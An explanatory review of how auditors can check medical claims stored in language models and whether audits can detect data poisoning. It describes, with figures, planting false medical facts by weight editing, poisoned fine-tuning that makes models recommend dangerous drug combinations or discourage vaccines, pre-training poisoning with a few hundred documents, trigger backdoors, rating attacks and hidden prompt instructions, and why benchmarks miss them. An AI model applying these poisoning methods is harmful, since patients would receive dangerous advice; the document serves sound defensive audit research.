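# Auditing the medical knowledge stored in language models, and whether audits can detect data poisoning

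## What an audit of stored medical knowledge examines

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including a good deal about medicine, so the trained model can answer medical questions without consulting a textbook or search engine. The medical claims it can produce this way are its stored medical knowledge, and some of them are false. An audit of this knowledge collects statements from the trained model, checks them, and tries to establish how the false ones got in, including whether someone put them there on purpose. The audit is "post hoc" because it starts after training has ended.

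Hospitals and patients already depend on such models. Current uses include summaries of health records, conversations with patients and early decision support (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*).

### How a model comes to hold a medical claim

A model reads text as tokens, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as word-sized pieces. The model itself is a network of small computing units in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the network sees a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. For a text of tokens c₁ to cₙ, the quantity to minimise is

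−Σ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁).

A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so a sentence calling a drug safe trains the network in the same way as one calling it dangerous. Which claim the network reproduces depends largely on how often each occurs in the training text and in what context.

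Pre-training, which produces a base model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers of medical models usually start with a base model and keep training it on medical text with the same next-token objective, which is called continual pre-training. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes a typical example, in which developers further trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 35,000 articles from clinical guidelines, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers.

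Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses much less text, usually questions paired with good answers, so the model learns to respond helpfully instead of continuing a document. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. As Ren and colleagues describe, medical fine-tuning sets often contain answers written by a stronger model. Its mistakes can presumably pass to the weaker model. A false claim can enter at any of these stages.

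A trained model stores what it knows about drugs as weights rather than sentences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of how weights can hold a fact. Suppose one unit becomes active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another represents "in San Francisco". A single large weight between them is enough to store the bridge's location, because the bridge unit then activates the city unit and the model names the right city.

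One account treats part of each layer, the MLP (a block that processes each token's numbers separately), as a kind of lookup memory. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the numbers representing a subject already carry all of its attributes, superimposed on one another, and that the MLP only picks out the one the question asks about. The paper showed this in a one-layer network that memorised random pairings, which is much simpler than a medical model, so how large models store facts remains an open question. In practice, a claim counts as "stored" if the weights make it a likely continuation of a suitable prompt, and this definition is less contentious.

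The network converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers. Each layer transforms the lists from the layer before, and the last layer's numbers yield the probabilities for the next token. The numbers along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations are computed anew for every text, so they give an auditor the most direct view available of how the network processes a particular question.

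### One claim, from question to repair

Auditors often write a medical claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney impairment). Metformin is a diabetes drug that can cause lactic acidosis, which can be fatal, in patients with poor kidney function. The US Food and Drug Administration (2016) rules it out for patients whose eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30 mL/minute/1.73 m².

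To audit this triple, an auditor first asks the model directly whether a patient with an eGFR of 22 may take metformin. Suppose the model answers yes. The auditor checks the answer against a reference source, here the drug label, and finds that the label contradicts it. The auditor now knows that the model's claim is false, but not why the model made it.

Next, the auditor can record the network's activations while it processes the false statement and check whether they resemble those for statements the model treats as true. The auditor can also replace the activations in some layers with those from another run to see which replacements change the answer. To look for tampering, the auditor might put the same question to an earlier version of the model or search the training data for the source of the claim. Finally, someone has to correct the model, by further training or by editing the weights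 directly, and check that the correction holds under other wordings and has not damaged the model's other knowledge.

Triples are convenient because a computer can compare thousands of them, but they leave out conditions. In its notice, the FDA also advises against *starting* metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and tells doctors to weigh the benefits and risks when the eGFR of a patient already on the drug falls below 45. A triple containing only a drug, a relation and a disease cannot record these conditions. An auditor who reduces such advice to triples will report false contradictions between statements that apply under different conditions.

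### Why a model may state something false

The wrong answer about the patient with an eGFR of 22 could be a planted claim, one that someone put into the training data or the weights. This does happen outside laboratories, at least in mild form. In early 2024 a Swedish researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two absurd research papers, one of which said it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April several leading chatbots were describing the disease as real. The chatbots may not have stored the claim, however, because a chatbot with web search can repeat a page it has just found. In that case an audit of the weights would find nothing.

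A false medical claim found in an audit could equally be an accident or the result of deliberate poisoning. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, point out that people often misrepresent scientific findings online, and a model trained on the web learns from these errors too. Models also produce false statements that never appeared in any text, by pairing a familiar drug with a plausible-sounding use.

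Some answers are wrong only because they are outdated. Until 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advised against metformin for patients with moderately reduced kidney function, meaning a filtration rate of 30 to 59 ml/min. EMA's *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded* (2016) allowed the drug for these patients at an adjusted dose. A model trained mostly on earlier documents may still advise against it for a patient with a rate of 50.

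It is hard to measure how often models repeat outdated medical conclusions. Vladika and colleagues built 16,501 questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question, and identified 512 whose verdict had changed over the years. Eight models gave the superseded verdict 32% to 41% of the time. But there were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information), so random guessing would pick the old one about a third of the time. Their analysis of the training data for OLMo 2, a fully open model, is more informative. Older reviews appear in it more often than recent ones, which would favor the older conclusions.

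*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) seems to show the opposite. When asked for the guideline from a specific past year, models reached only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Both findings can be true, because a model may retain an old recommendation without reliably linking it to its date. If so, asking the model how old its claim is will not help the auditor much. Supplying the new guideline does not fully solve the problem either. When Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave revised guidelines to the small open model Qwen3-4B in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, 90.8% of its responses recognised the revision but only 58.5% incorporated it in full.

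When experts disagree, whether an answer counts as false depends on which authority the auditor uses. For example, the answer that a patient with an eGFR of 40 can start metformin contradicts the FDA, which recommends against it, but agrees with the EMA, which permits it at an adapted dose. It also agrees with an international kidney guideline, which *Chronic Kidney Disease in Diabetes* (2021) summarises for family doctors, that includes metformin in first-line treatment for eGFRs as low as 30.

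Only the planted claim is poisoning, because data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It differs from the other claims in its history and intent, which the weights may not record. If a careless blogger and an attacker publish the same false sentence about metformin equally often, the training procedure makes the same adjustments for both. The model's answer is equally fluent whatever its origin, and it carries no date or source that an auditor could trust. An attacker could also choose a claim that was once correct, such as the old European restriction, so that it passes for outdated knowledge.

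A contradiction between a model's answer and the reference source is a reason to look further, but on its own it is very weak evidence of an attack, because models make many ordinary mistakes. On the full set of 16,501 questions in *Facts Fade Fast*, the best of the eight models scored 45.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Some of that shortfall comes from errors in the labels, which a language model assigned and which were right in 92 of 100 checked cases. Even so, an auditor who treated every contradiction as possible poisoning would have to investigate many ordinary mistakes.

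### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Much of the research on poisoning concerns attacks that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt. The attacker adds the trigger, such as the letters "cf", to some training examples and pairs it with the unwanted behaviour. The trained model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the trigger as a function that modifies the input. It may insert a word or make a subtler change, such as altering the sentence structure. It may also be the identity function, which leaves the input unchanged, so the poisoned behaviour appears on ordinary prompts.

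A planted medical fact usually belongs to this "identity" case. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies such cases, in which false content enters during training and later prompts contain no cue to activate it. One of its examples, which is not medical, is a set of Facebook posts from January 2020 that greatly exaggerated arson arrests during Australia's bushfires. Training a model on these posts was poisoning because the researchers did it deliberately, but it would have been an honest error if a developer had collected the same posts along with the rest of the web.

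If the poisoning depends on a trigger, an auditor may ask the right medical question and still get the correct answer, because the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. If there is no trigger, anyone who asks about the false claim can elicit it, but the auditor has to think to ask about that claim among a very large number of others. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMLS, a US collection of linked medical vocabularies, covers 3.49 million concepts. There are many times more possible triples to check.

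An attacker can also plant a false claim without changing the training data. Fendley and colleagues reserve the term "model poisoning" for attacks on the training procedure itself, after which the victim receives a finished, compromised model. Editing the weights directly has a similar result. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports inserting false biomedical facts by changing just 1.1% of the weights. A search of the original training data would not find claims planted in these ways.

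### What different auditors have to work with

How far an audit can go depends on the auditor's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect weights and activations. Grey-box access falls in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers built the model, including its training data. For medical claims, it is useful to consider separately whether the auditor can see token probabilities and whether they have a clean predecessor, a version of the model from before the suspect training.

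| What the auditor has | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Questioning the model, checking answers against references, testing whether a false claim affects advice and decisions |
| Token probabilities | Measuring how strongly the model prefers one answer, even where the written answer stays the same |
| Weights and activations | Locating a claim in the layers, training classifiers on activations, stronger searches for triggers, repairing the weights |
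| A clean predecessor | Finding which claims changed during the suspect training |
| The training data | Searching for the text that taught the claim |

Having the access described in one row does not guarantee having the access described in another. A hospital might have all of an open model's weights but know almost nothing about its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes that data. A predecessor is useful for comparison even if the auditor can see only its outputs. For the medical model built on Llama-2-7B, the obvious predecessor is Llama-2-7B itself, which anyone can download. However, it is "clean" only with respect to the later medical training. A false claim learned during Llama's own pre-training would be in both models, so comparing them would not reveal it. The comparison would also show differences that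 come from legitimate learning from millions of papers.

Training data gives the most direct evidence of where a claim came from, but few auditors have access to it. Vladika and colleagues could search OLMo 2's training data because its developers publish it, and they found 144,493 mentions by name of the journal that publishes Cochrane reviews. This kind of search isn't possible for most popular models. Even a successful search identifies only a text and perhaps a website, and doesn't show whether the writer meant to poison a model.

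Outside evaluators of the leading commercial models often work only with outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators also receive limited and often unverifiable information, and have days rather than weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were tests for dangerous capabilities, but there is little reason to expect that medical auditors would get better access. Companies have reason to be cautious, because token probabilities alone can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's design. Casper and colleagues describe one compromise, in which auditors can run whatever analyses they like on the company's own system but can't copy the weights. Until such arrangements are common, methods that need weights or training data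 will mostly be tested on small open models, often with planted facts unrelated to medicine.

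## How false medical claims have been planted in experiments

Nearly all the evidence on planted medical claims comes from experiments in which researchers planted the claims themselves. These experiments are useful for designing audits because the researchers know which claims are false and how they got into the model, so they can see which tests detect them. Researchers have edited the weights of trained models, fine-tuned models on bad answers, put misinformation into pre-training text and, with non-medical claims, given dishonest ratings to a model's replies.

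### Editing the weights of a finished model

A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers will probably run an open model, often one that somebody else has adapted and re-uploaded. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* examines what a dishonest person could do to such a model before the hospital downloads it. The researchers tested four models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B, a medical model built on Llama-2. For each false claim, they changed part of one MLP block, about 1.1% of the weights, so that the model linked a subject such as insulin to a false object.

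The researchers tested this on 1,025 biomedical facts. A typical prompt began a sentence about what insulin treats, and they compared the probability of the right ending (hyperglycemia, or high blood sugar) with that of the wrong one (hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar). After the edits, the wrong endings became much more probable and the right ones less probable, including when the prompts were reworded. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the test items. A doctor checked 50 of them and found 47 fully consistent with the intended false claim.

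The false claims also affected longer answers. After the researchers edited GPT-J to link nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, to high blood sugar, the model described the drug as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. When they planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model's text about aspirin mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often.

The main check on general performance was perplexity, which stayed the same. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per-token loss, so a lower value means the model predicts a text better. It is a poor way to detect a single false fact, because it averages over every token. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of one correct token in a 10,000-token text from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises by 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.00045, and perplexity rises by less than 0.05%.

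The damage can show up on an exam if the planted claims relate to its questions. The researchers wrote 1,048 false statements, each related to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and used them to alter Llama-3-8B. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions, though a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

### Fine-tuning on poisoned answers

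Fine-tuning is a cruder way to plant a claim than direct editing. In the same paper's comparison, it succeeded less often and disturbed unrelated answers more. But the attacker doesn't need to know where a model stores a fact, and fine-tuning also works on commercial models whose weights the attacker never sees.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on BioGPT, a biomedical model based on the older GPT-2 design. They attacked the published model and a version they had trained further on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. For the fine-tuning attack, they used another language model to write fluent answers that included an unsuitable treatment. The poisoned BioGPT then recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, for diarrhoea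 instead of the correct drug, loperamide. It explained how mesna protects the bladder lining, as if that helped with diarrhoea. The paper calls "mesna" a trigger word, but the word appeared in the model's answer to an ordinary question.

Das and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that standard measures can hardly tell poisoned answers from clean ones. The poisoned answers did about as well as the clean ones on fluency and coherence. But on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, the model version trained on hospital notes fell from 1.00 to 0.73 after poisoned fine-tuning and to 0.31 after weight editing. An auditor who had the right answers to these questions could therefore have detected a problem. The researchers don't report what share of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and they didn't run a standard medical exam, so we don't know whether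 general medical scores would have changed.

A larger experiment did include such exams. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned commercial and open models on summaries of 1,000 hospital discharge notes. The clean versions paired each note with ordinary advice, while the poisoned versions used advice that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, added ibuprofen alongside the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or called for a long list of unnecessary scans. The researchers then tested the models on 200 other notes. The table shows the share of patients for whom each model made a recommendation, first after clean fine-tuning and then after poisoned fine-tuning.

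| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Harmful drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |

The models gave the bad advice without any trigger word in the prompt. They also gave it for patient summaries from published case reports, which they hadn't seen in training. They had learned something closer to a habit of recommending things than a single false statement, although each answer came with a medical justification that could mislead a reader. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell malicious responses from clean ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would normally do far better, so the figure presumably covers only the malicious responses, nearly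 all of which GPT-4 labeled clean.

With Llama-2 70B, the choice of baseline could mislead an auditor. Before any fine-tuning, the model recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients. Compared with that baseline, the poisoned model's rate was about five percentage points lower, while the harmless, cleanly fine-tuned model's was 79 points higher, so the harmless model would look much more suspicious.

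The attack needed a lot of bad data. Harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about three quarters. Yang and colleagues varied the share within one fairly small set of notes, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of bad answers from that of their proportion.

The exams tested versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on poisoned answers, using three common sets of medical questions. The poisoned models scored between 6.5 percentage points lower and 2.7 points higher than their clean counterparts. The largest fall was on PubMedQA, where the model with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart 67.7%. By a rough calculation, this gap is three times its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. But an auditor who had only the poisoned model could not have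 told from its score that it was poisoned, because another clean model scored 61.6% on the same test.

### Misinformation in the pre-training text

Fine-tuning attacks require some control over a fairly small, often curated dataset, whereas pre-training text comes largely from the open web, where anybody can publish. The main medical experiment on poisoning pre-training data is a 2025 Nature Medicine study by Alber and colleagues, summarised in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). When medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

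The study also tested a screen that compares a model's output with biomedical knowledge graphs. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output (its recall), far more than the benchmarks did, and 81.3% of its flags were correct (its precision). However, it can only catch false claims that the model has stated.

Expressing the amount of poisoned text as a percentage can make such an attack sound harder for large models, because 0.001% of a bigger dataset is more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of poisoned documents has to grow with the model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens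 per weight in the standard runs. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

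Souly and colleagues tested triggers, though, and not a false medical fact. Clean training text contains almost nothing that teaches the model a different response to a trigger phrase. A false claim about metformin competes with every correct sentence about metformin, and a larger dataset contains more of those. The number of documents needed to plant a medical falsehood may well therefore grow with the dataset.

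*Layer of Truth* (2025), which planted false non-medical facts by continual pre-training, gives some evidence for and against the idea that a false claim's effect depends only on how much correct text competes with it. A larger poisoned share changed more answers, which fits the idea. But concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, whereas competition from correct text alone should have made the common facts harder to change.

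The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 2.6 million tokens, or around 1,500 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. That is six times their 250 documents, but one determined person could still easily produce that many. With either number, a large training set by itself offers little protection.

In a review of medical AI security, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw on 41 studies and conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, whatever the size of the dataset, typically with success rates of at least 60%. Those studies include image classifiers as well as language models, so the range is little help in estimating how many documents it takes to change one medical claim. The figure they give for detection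 time, commonly 6 to 12 months, is also an estimate and accompanies eight hypothetical attack scenarios.

The bixonimania hoax that Smithsonian Magazine described used only four documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the trigger experiment. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that the chatbots had not stored the claim. But they could still have stored it, because no true account of bixonimania existed to compete with the false one, and copies of the documents may have spread.

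Planted behaviour may also fade before a model is used in a hospital. In one of their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether such triggers survive the fine-tuning that turns a realistic base model into an assistant. Adding clean data does not reliably weaken poisoning, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

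### False knowledge from user ratings

Many chatbots collect user ratings of their answers, which developers use to train later versions. An attacker can exploit this without access to the training files. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who can only write prompts and give a thumbs up or down. The user gets the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and rewards the false one. The claims were not medical. One set described an invented animal called a wag, and another was fake financial news.

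The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 ratings, of which 10% were malicious. In two-option multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for the false statement about the animal rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the target question. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60%. The unmodified model already picked the fake news 34% of the time, and this rose to 73% even when 10,000 honest ratings diluted 100 malicious ones.

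The attack was less effective on open questions. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model's answer did not change with datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were malicious. False content appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, where it was in 16% of the answers. The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimisation, another common training method, where the paper reports 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. A few hundred malicious ratings can therefore change which of two statements a model chooses, but it takes many more before the model gives the false one in an open answer.

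Hillel and colleagues had more success getting a model to write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its open-ended solutions. They suggest that ratings shift a model more easily towards something it can already do than towards a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If that holds in medicine, dishonest ratings would more easily make a model favour one real drug over another than teach it an imaginary disease. Abtahi and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which an insider with access to the feedback system biases a clinical model's drug recommendations, but nobody carried it out.

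### Why standard tests miss planted claims

A medical benchmark contains a fixed sample of questions, which will not cover most planted claims. On an exam with 1,000 questions, a false claim that makes the model miss one question lowers its score by 0.1 percentage points. The standard errors of the MedQA scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment are about 1.1 points, so a drop that small could not be distinguished from chance variation. Even their much broader poisoning, which changed the advice for most patients, left scores about the same, because few exam questions are about whether a particular patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine or an MRI.

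Even a benchmark that covers the right clinical task can miss poisoning that depends on a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on four clinical models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The models kept their accuracy on records without the trigger, so ordinary validation would have missed the attack. It corrupted the models' predictions rather than planting a false medical claim.

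The way a test is scored can matter as much as its questions. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) poisons question-answering models in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. The attack almost always made the models insert promotional content after a trigger. Automatic scores for the triggered answers stayed close to those of clean models. But scores from a language model acting as judge dropped noticeably, particularly on medical questions, because the judge's instructions counted promotional content as bias or misinformation. A test can therefore catch a planted claim if it happens to include the affected question and is scored on what the answer asserts.

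### What the attacks leave for an auditor to find

The false answer itself is the most dependable trace of an attack, but how easily an auditor can elicit it depends on the attack method. Claims planted by weight editing still appeared when prompts were reworded. In the poisoned GPT-4o, however, rewording the prompts cut the attack's success by 43% on average, so an auditor who tried only one phrasing might have greatly underestimated the problem. An attacker can recover most of that loss by also training on reworded prompts. After attacks through user ratings, a forced choice between two statements may reveal a preference that an open question doesn't.

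Planting a false claim can also change what a model says about related topics. If the planted claim is that aspirin treats cancer, an auditor who never asks about it might still notice that the model brings up chemotherapy when discussing aspirin. No one has tested how often this would lead an auditor to an unknown planted claim.

An auditor may be able to detect weight editing from the weights. If the developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from the weights, anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare the two. A mismatch proves only that someone changed the model, which legitimate fine-tuning also does. If the developer's own copy contains the false claim, the hashes will match. Poisoned fine-tuning may also be detectable from the weights, though less clearly. In Llama-3.3 70B, the small weight matrices that fine-tuning adds had larger values when more of the data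 was poisoned. Yang and colleagues point out that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether one model's values are unusually large.

If an attacker poisons the pre-training or fine-tuning data, the false text remains in that data, where an auditor with access could look for it. An attack through ratings would leave evidence in the feedback logs, as a run of odd prompts with approving ratings, and a search of the web text would not find it.

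Harmful advice can come from instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Yang and colleagues also tested hidden instructions that a third-party product adds to the user's prompt, and these cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1% of patients to 6.5%. An auditor who gets bad advice from a finished product should therefore ask the model the same question without those instructions before looking for a planted claim inside it.

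## Drawing medical claims out of a model by questioning it

An auditor can find out what a model has stored about metformin by asking it, but the result depends on how the auditor asks. The auditor can present a finished statement and ask whether it is true, let the model complete a sentence, compare the probabilities of two possible endings, or request everything the model can state about the drug. The last method can turn up a false claim that nobody suspected, but the answer leaves out much of what the model has stored. The other methods test only claims the auditor has already thought of.

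### Judging statements true or false

Exam questions are a poor check on single facts, because a model can state a fact correctly and still go wrong when applying it to a patient. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset, in which each question concerns one relation between two medical concepts.

They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the medical terms in existing collections of medical questions, then looked up each term in UMLS and gathered the triples that contained it. After they removed duplicates and faulty entries, about 200 kinds of relation remained. Language models wrote a sentence template for each relation, and human experts checked the templates. The template for contraindications is roughly "[drug] is a contraindicated drug for [disease]", and filling in the drug and disease from the original triple gives a true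 statement.

To make false statements, the researchers replaced the object of the triple with three others, picked at random from the same UMLS category (hormones, for example, or symptoms). They discarded a replacement if it produced another triple in their collection, which happened less than 1% of the time. A few of these statements may still be true, because the check covered only the triples they had collected and UMLS isn't a perfect reference. The dataset has 3,000 questions, with three false statements for every true one.

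With this design, a model that answers "false" every time scores 75%, so the overall score is hard to interpret without separate accuracies for the true and false statements. The last column of the table is the plain average of those two accuracies. A model that always answers "false" would score only 50% on this measure.

| Models | Overall | True statements | False statements | Average of the two |
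|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models | 83% | 69% | 88% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3 models | 77% | 78% | 77% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion weights) | 68% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion) | 59% | 46% | 63% | 54.5% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 82% | 74% | 84% | 79% |
| Me-LLaMA-13B (medical) | 83% | 79% | 85% | 82% |

The Llama 3 models did worse overall than a model that always answers "false", and the Claude 3 models did only two points better than that. But the Claude 3 models could tell true statements from false ones fairly well, which the Llama 3 models mostly could not do. The Llama 3 models accepted 39% of the true statements and 23% of the false ones. Because most statements in the dataset were false, only about 36% of those they accepted were true.

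The 23% figure matters most to an auditor looking for planted claims, because a Llama 3 model given 1,000 false statements would accept about 230 of them even if no one had attacked it.

Most of the models rejected false statements more reliably than they accepted true ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards scepticism, which may come from a lack of medical knowledge. The false statements are also often easy to reject. For example, a model can reject the claim that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, without having stored anything about the tablet's ingredients (although GPT-4o-mini accepted it). An attacker would choose a more plausible claim. Asking about both a claim and its opposite helps reveal a bias towards rejection, since a model that rejects both "metformin is safe in severe kidney impairment" and "metformin is unsafe in severe kidney impairment"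 is rejecting statements regardless of their content.

Li and colleagues also tested calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 statements an 80% probability of being true, about 80 of them will be true. They sorted statements into 20 bins by the model's probability and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of its statements that were true. The general-purpose open models were often far off, and some were overconfident at one level and underconfident at another. Meditron-7B was overconfident, particularly between 40% and 80%, while Me-LLaMA-13B was close to perfectly calibrated above 50%. If a poorly calibrated model gives a false claim a 95% probability, that is no sign that someone planted the claim, because such models are also very confident about some of their ordinary mistakes.

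Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 95% on proteins to 41% on signs and symptoms. The researchers attribute the weak categories mainly to rare conditions and drugs, such as swallow syncope (fainting while swallowing) and the steroid fluprednisolone. They found that categories with low accuracy tended to have terms that appear less often in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Random guessing would score about 50%, so 41% suggests some other problem as well, perhaps wrong labels or clumsy templates. A rare disease would still be a good choice for an attacker who wants a planted claim to pass for an honest error.

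All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Current models would very likely do better, but it's unclear by how much on single medical facts. Even *LABEL*, a November 2026 study of drug knowledge by Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, used small open models from 2024.

### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

A model that gives the right answer may be almost certain of it or nearly undecided. If the auditor can see token probabilities, the log-likelihood difference (LLD) distinguishes the two cases. For a prompt x, a correct answer a⁺ and a false answer a⁻, it is

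LLD = log P(a⁺ | x) − log P(a⁻ | x).

A positive LLD means that the model prefers the correct answer. Suppose a model is given the prompt "Insulin is a drug used to treat" and assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct ending, "hyperglycemia", and 0.06 to the false one, "hypoglycemia". The LLD is ln(0.30/0.06), or about 1.61. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.15, the LLD falls to 0.29. The model still prefers the correct answer, so a true-or-false question might show no change, but its preference has shrunk from 5:1 to 4:3. At 0.05 and 0.40, the LLD would be −2.08, and the model would usually complete the sentence wrongly.

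Many medical terms take several tokens, so an answer's score depends on how the auditor combines the token probabilities. Suppose that after "Metformin is contraindicated in patients with", the correct answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and a false answer has one token with a probability of 0.18. If the auditor adds the log-probabilities, the correct answer gets −1.82 and the false one −1.71, so the false answer scores slightly higher. If the auditor averages them over the tokens instead, the correct answer gets −0.61 and the false one stays at −1.71, so the correct answer scores much higher. Adding penalises long names, while averaging favours names whose later tokens are easy to guess from the first. An auditor should choose one method in advance and report it.

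Common words cause another distortion. A model is more likely to write "high blood pressure" than the name of a rare tumour after almost any drug name. To correct for this, the auditor can compute the LLD for the same two answers with other drugs in the prompt and see whether the drug in question stands out. If token probabilities aren't available, the auditor can ask the same question many times with random sampling switched on and count the answers. That works badly for unlikely answers, since one with a 1% probability will be missing from 100 attempts more than a third of the time.

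Rayeed and colleagues used the averaging method to test models on facts from PrimeKG, a knowledge graph that links drugs to diseases. Each prompt began a sentence about a drug, and the model's answer was whichever of five diseases had the highest average log-probability per token. Four of the five were random wrong answers, so guessing would score 20%. Across five Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on what drugs treat rose from 31.5% in the smallest (0.5 billion weights) to 49.8% in the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size.

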